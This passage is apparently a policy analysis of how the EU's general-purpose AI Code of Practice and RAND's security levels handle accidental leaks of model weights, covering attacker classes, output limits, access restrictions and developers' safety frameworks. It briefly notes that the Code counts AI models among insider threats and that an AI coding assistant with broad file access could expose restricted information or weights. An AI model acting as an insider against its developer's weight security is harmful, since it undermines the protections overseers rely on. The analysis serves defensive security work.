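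This would make the five-day deadline almost redundant, since Measure 9.3 already sets separate deadlines for those harms. It makes more sense to treat the deadline as an extra promise by signatories. But the Commission would struggle to fine a company under Article 55 for failing to report a leak that had not yet hurt anyone. A provider outside the Code, such as Meta, has only the Act's definition to follow, so a leak might become reportable months later, when a criminal used the weights in an attack that shut down a hospital.

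### From a fixed level to a self-chosen goal

An earlier version of the Code, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, set a firmer security target. It would have required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". SL3 is the third of five security levels devised by RAND, an American research institute. The commitment was meant to stop "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries", including human or AI insiders, from gaining access to unreleased weights, and it did not mention accidents.

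In the final text of July 2025, each provider sets its own security goal, and RAND's report appears only as an example of guidance with which a provider can compare its security. The goal must still cover outside attackers who, according to the glossary, are roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The final text gives providers more say than the third draft did over how they deal with deliberate attacks. It is also clearer about accidents, because the definition of insider threats now mentions them.

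Companies had lobbied against detailed security rules since at least the second draft, which appeared on 19 December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). In a joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model providers called the draft's security commitment "overly prescriptive" and said it relied on untested controls. They wanted the measures on storing and accessing weights removed, arguing that intellectual property law already protected weights. They also warned that disclosing where weights are stored would itself create a security risk.

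Microsoft made a milder case in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, asking for "risk-based and outcome-oriented" measures instead of prescriptive ones, with technical standards supplying the detail where possible. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbyists' register, records that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent its comments to the economics ministry in February 2025. In its April comments, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft still found some provisions "overly complex, inflexible". Ten trade associations asked for a "significantly simpler, less prescriptive" Code in EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), though none of their examples concerned security.

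The final text addresses much of Microsoft's objection. It keeps the detailed list but lets providers substitute their own methods, and it requires some of the more demanding techniques only "as appropriate". One of these is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights while a model runs. The final text also addresses the worry about storage locations, because the registry of copies is internal and providers do not have to publish it.

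The intellectual property argument was never strong, because legal remedies come after a leak and, as with LLaMA, cannot recover copies people have already made.

The case for prescriptive rules is stronger than the companies acknowledged, particularly for accidents. A provider that sets its own goals will tend to guard against the dangers it has thought of, but accidents often come from something nobody considered, such as a default setting. A requirement to record every copy works even if nobody has foreseen how a copy might leak. The final Code keeps that requirement but lets a provider substitute its own method, so the AI Office will need enough technical staff to judge whether the substitute works as well.

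## What RAND's security levels do about accidents

Measure 7.3 of the Code of Practice requires providers to state in the Model Report how their security compares with outside guidance, and names RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) as an example. That report is about attackers, and covers only the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of the weights of the most advanced models, where mimicry means training another model to imitate the original. It considers accidents only as openings for an attacker, but many of its measures would also prevent accidental leaks.

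### How the levels work

RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to obtain model weights, from published sources and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen of the experts were senior staff at leading AI companies, and most of the others worked in government or the security industry. The attack vectors fall into nine categories and range from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Nearly all of them have succeeded against real organisations.

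RAND also sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reuses the same definitions.

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely to stop amateur attempts |
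| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely to stop most opportunistic efforts by professionals |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and skill but real access | SL3: likely to stop crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: leading state groups | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and help from a state | SL4: likely to stop most of these groups' standard operations |
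| OC5: the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, and techniques years ahead of public knowledge | SL5: could plausibly stop most of these states' top-priority operations |

The experts scored, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible it was for each class to use each vector against an ordinary technology company with SL1 protection. RAND then placed the defence against a vector in the lowest level whose matching class scored above 1. For example, if a vector scored 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 3 for OC3, the defence would belong in SL3. RAND adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts, partly to give each level backup protection in case one defence failed. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also taken every measure in SL1 and SL2.

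### Attacks that begin with a mistake

Three of RAND's 38 attack vectors depend on an error by the defender, and one of these is incorrect configuration. For example, in 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and backups of employees' computers, because an access token gave access to more files than intended. That is enough space for the weights of 19 models with a trillion parameters each. RAND counts the size of weights as an advantage for defenders because large transfers are easier to notice, but if weights are left in an open folder, there is no transfer to notice until a stranger finds the folder and starts downloading them.

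Another vector is an extra, less secure copy of the weights. A company may forget files left over from training, or a researcher may make a temporary copy and never delete it. RAND's examples from outside AI include a Heathrow Airport employee who dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street in 2017. It held details of security patrols and measures to protect the Queen.

The remaining vector is exposed credentials, such as a password that a programmer leaves in public code. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub contain an unprotected secret of this kind. An exposed password may let a stranger download a model, though the exposure does not itself leak the model.

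According to RAND, more than 11% of over 20,000 publicly reported data breaches in the United States involved unintentional disclosure by the organisation itself. The figure covers all kinds of data, so it doesn't measure how often model weights leak by accident. The two model leaks RAND cites, of LLaMA and Mistral's model, were probably both deliberate.

### A forgotten copy at each level

Suppose a researcher copies a model's weights to a work laptop to investigate a bug, then forgets about them.

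At SL1 this breaks no clear rule. The company trusts staff to keep sensitive data on company devices. It encrypts the weights as best it can and logs who opened them, but nobody could tell from the log that a copy is still on the laptop a year later.

SL2 forbids the copy, because weights may be stored only on servers. The company must either block such copies or search its network for them regularly. But researchers may copy weights to another internal server, and RAND accepts "multiple untracked copies" of this kind as long as each has the required protection. A forgotten copy could stay on a server for years and become public when somebody changes a setting.

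SL2 does include two measures aimed directly at such errors. The company monitors its critical security settings and trains the people who manage weight storage to avoid configuration errors. The Code's Appendix 4 doesn't ask for this training.

At SL3 the researcher could not have made the copy alone. The company keeps its weights in a few centrally managed places, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. Authorised researchers cannot read the files directly. They can use functions that the security team has approved, run their own code on a server that limits how much data leaves it, or work freely on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

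RAND's example of an output limit is 400 kilobytes an hour. For a one-terabyte model, that gives:

1,000,000,000 kilobytes ÷ 400 kilobytes per hour = 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years

RAND advises companies to treat a model as at most a tenth the size of its file, because a thief could store the weights less precisely or take only some of them. Even at that size, copying the model under the limit would take more than 28 years. The limit works just as well against an engineer who types the wrong command.

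SL4 builds the output limit into hardware, so a software error is less likely to remove it. At SL5, the company stores weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies it needs to serve customers. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design that uses devices to let data travel in only one direction.

Isolation can also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that classified networks that were supposed to have no connection to the internet unintentionally communicated with it about 300 times a year.

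### Does a ranking of attackers suit accidents?

A company chooses its security level based on who might try to steal its weights and how capable they are. This is a poor guide to accidents, because they don't involve an attacker. A company that expects only opportunistic hackers might reasonably choose SL2, but its engineers are no less likely to misplace a file than engineers at a company targeted by foreign spies.

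RAND's rule for placing measures makes this worse. Finding an open folder takes little skill, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated configuration errors and exposed credentials as feasible openings even for amateurs, so the rule would put defences against them in SL1. Yet central storage and restricted interfaces, the measures that would do most to prevent a forgotten copy, appear only in SL3, where one of RAND's main aims is to stop insiders. RAND says that SL2 leaves insider threats out of its threat model, even though they are "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". RAND's insiders are people who attack their employer, so a careless employee is not strictly part of the threat model at SL3 either.

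Security measures designed to stop theft can also prevent accidents. Restricting who can copy the weights and keeping fewer copies leaves fewer for staff to forget or lose track of. Under SL3, companies should also enforce their rules through software where possible, instead of relying on staff to remember them. RAND illustrates this with an accident in which people sent millions of emails to Mali's .ml addresses instead of the US military's .mil addresses.

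This reply is convincing for SL3 and above, but much less convincing for SL2, which allows untracked copies. Even SL3 may miss some accidents. For example, a company that publishes some of its models could upload the wrong file, and the approval rule would catch this only if the company treated each publication as a new copy of the weights. RAND also doesn't cover what a company should do once its weights have leaked, so a provider would have to plan for that separately.

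### How many people should have access?

Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company reduces the number of people with access to the low tens. Others thought such a large reduction unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's SL3 allows up to 100 people to run their own code under an output limit, up to 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies.

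These limits would slow research. Many existing tools, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works inside), need full access to the weights. A company at SL3 would have to rebuild those tools or move the work to an isolated room. This would slow some safety research as well as commercial work. Security staff must also review sensitive actions in advance, which RAND admits may cause significant delays. Some of the experts called output limits very useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate work without stopping thieves.

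The experts in the 2026 study had a similar argument. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, they disagreed about whether strong security was worth the price for a particular organisation, but did not generally deny either the need for it or the expense.

For accidents, a simple calculation supports limiting access, up to a point. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing them by mistake in a given year, independently of everyone else. With n such people, the chance of at least one exposure is:

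1 − 0.999^n

This comes to about 63% for 1,000 people, 5% for 50 and 2% for 20. The 1 in 1,000 rate is invented, but at any similarly low rate, most of the benefit comes from removing the hundreds of people who don't need copies, and going from 50 people to 20 adds little.

The kind of access matters even more than the number of people, because someone who can only send text to a model cannot leave its weights in the wrong folder. A company with good interfaces could let many researchers work on a model with little extra risk of an accident. The case for limiting access to very few people is stronger when the concern is theft, since a determined insider will look for ways around an interface.

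### How closely the Code follows RAND

The Code's definition of "non-state external threats" is almost identical to the part of OC3 that covers outsiders. The number of people and the length of the operation are the same, and both assume major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the target. The budget limit is $1 million in RAND's definition and €1 million in the Code's.

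OC3 also includes insiders, whom the Code of Practice defines separately. Under "insider threats", the Code repeats all of RAND's examples of human insiders and adds AI models and accidental leakage. Accidents fit awkwardly there, probably because the drafters added them to a definition that RAND had written for attackers.

The final Code dropped the third draft's explicit SL3 requirement, but every Security Goal must still cover both outsiders and insiders of the kind SL3 is designed to stop. However, a provider could take every measure listed in Appendix 4 and still fall well short of SL3. The measures include limiting the number of people with less restricted access to the weights, but they don't set a maximum or require several people to approve a full copy.

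The comparison in the Model Report could help the AI Office notice such a gap. It would be less useful for accidents, because a provider could match RAND's SL2 closely and still have untracked copies of its weights. The Office would learn more by asking where every copy is and who can make another.

### Weights are easier to protect than ideas

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that developers use to build better models. They consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in May 2025, and listed 44 attack vectors, six of them new. They treat accidental disclosure by staff as a major risk that "technical controls alone cannot address". For example, an employee might reveal a valuable technique in a conference talk or a chat at a party.

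Unlike insights, weights are too large for someone to give away in conversation. To leak a model by accident, someone has to put a file in the wrong place or give the wrong person access to it, and software can prevent much of that. The study considers it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to isolate insights completely, whereas a company can keep its weights on a few central servers. We can therefore reasonably expect providers to do more to prevent accidental leaks of weights than to prevent careless talk. Recital 115 also mentions the protection of algorithms, but an engineer who gives away a training technique has not leaked a model in the ordinary sense.

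The study also warns that a company's own AI coding assistant, if it has broad access to internal files, might show employees information they aren't authorized to see. An assistant with permission to move files could make a similar mistake with weights, which is another reason to enforce copying limits through software as well as staff training.

### Which levels developers aim for

RAND describes its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company cannot get an SL3 certificate from RAND. Developers mostly publish the level they think a model should have. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a security level for each of its thresholds of dangerous capability. It presented these levels as minimums for the whole field and said some of its own practices might exceed them.

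Google set a higher target in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. According to a newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the standard for misuse risks is now "Security Level 2+", meaning RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These two groups make up OC3, so Google is aiming at roughly the same attackers as SL3. Whether this helps against accidents depends on whether the added measures restrict copying or mainly monitor for suspicious behaviour. The analysis welcomes the higher standard but criticises the framework for still relying on Google's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

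Anthropic uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company's 2026 policy keeps ASL-3 protections for its models and requires security against insiders. The policy mentions RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now argues some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. thezvi objects that Anthropic should try hard to do at least what it says everyone should have to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, still lists its industry-wide recommendations separately from its own safety roadmap.

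In a framework document for developers, METR calls for at least the SL3 goal. That is also a target, and none of these documents establishes what level a leading developer actually operates at.
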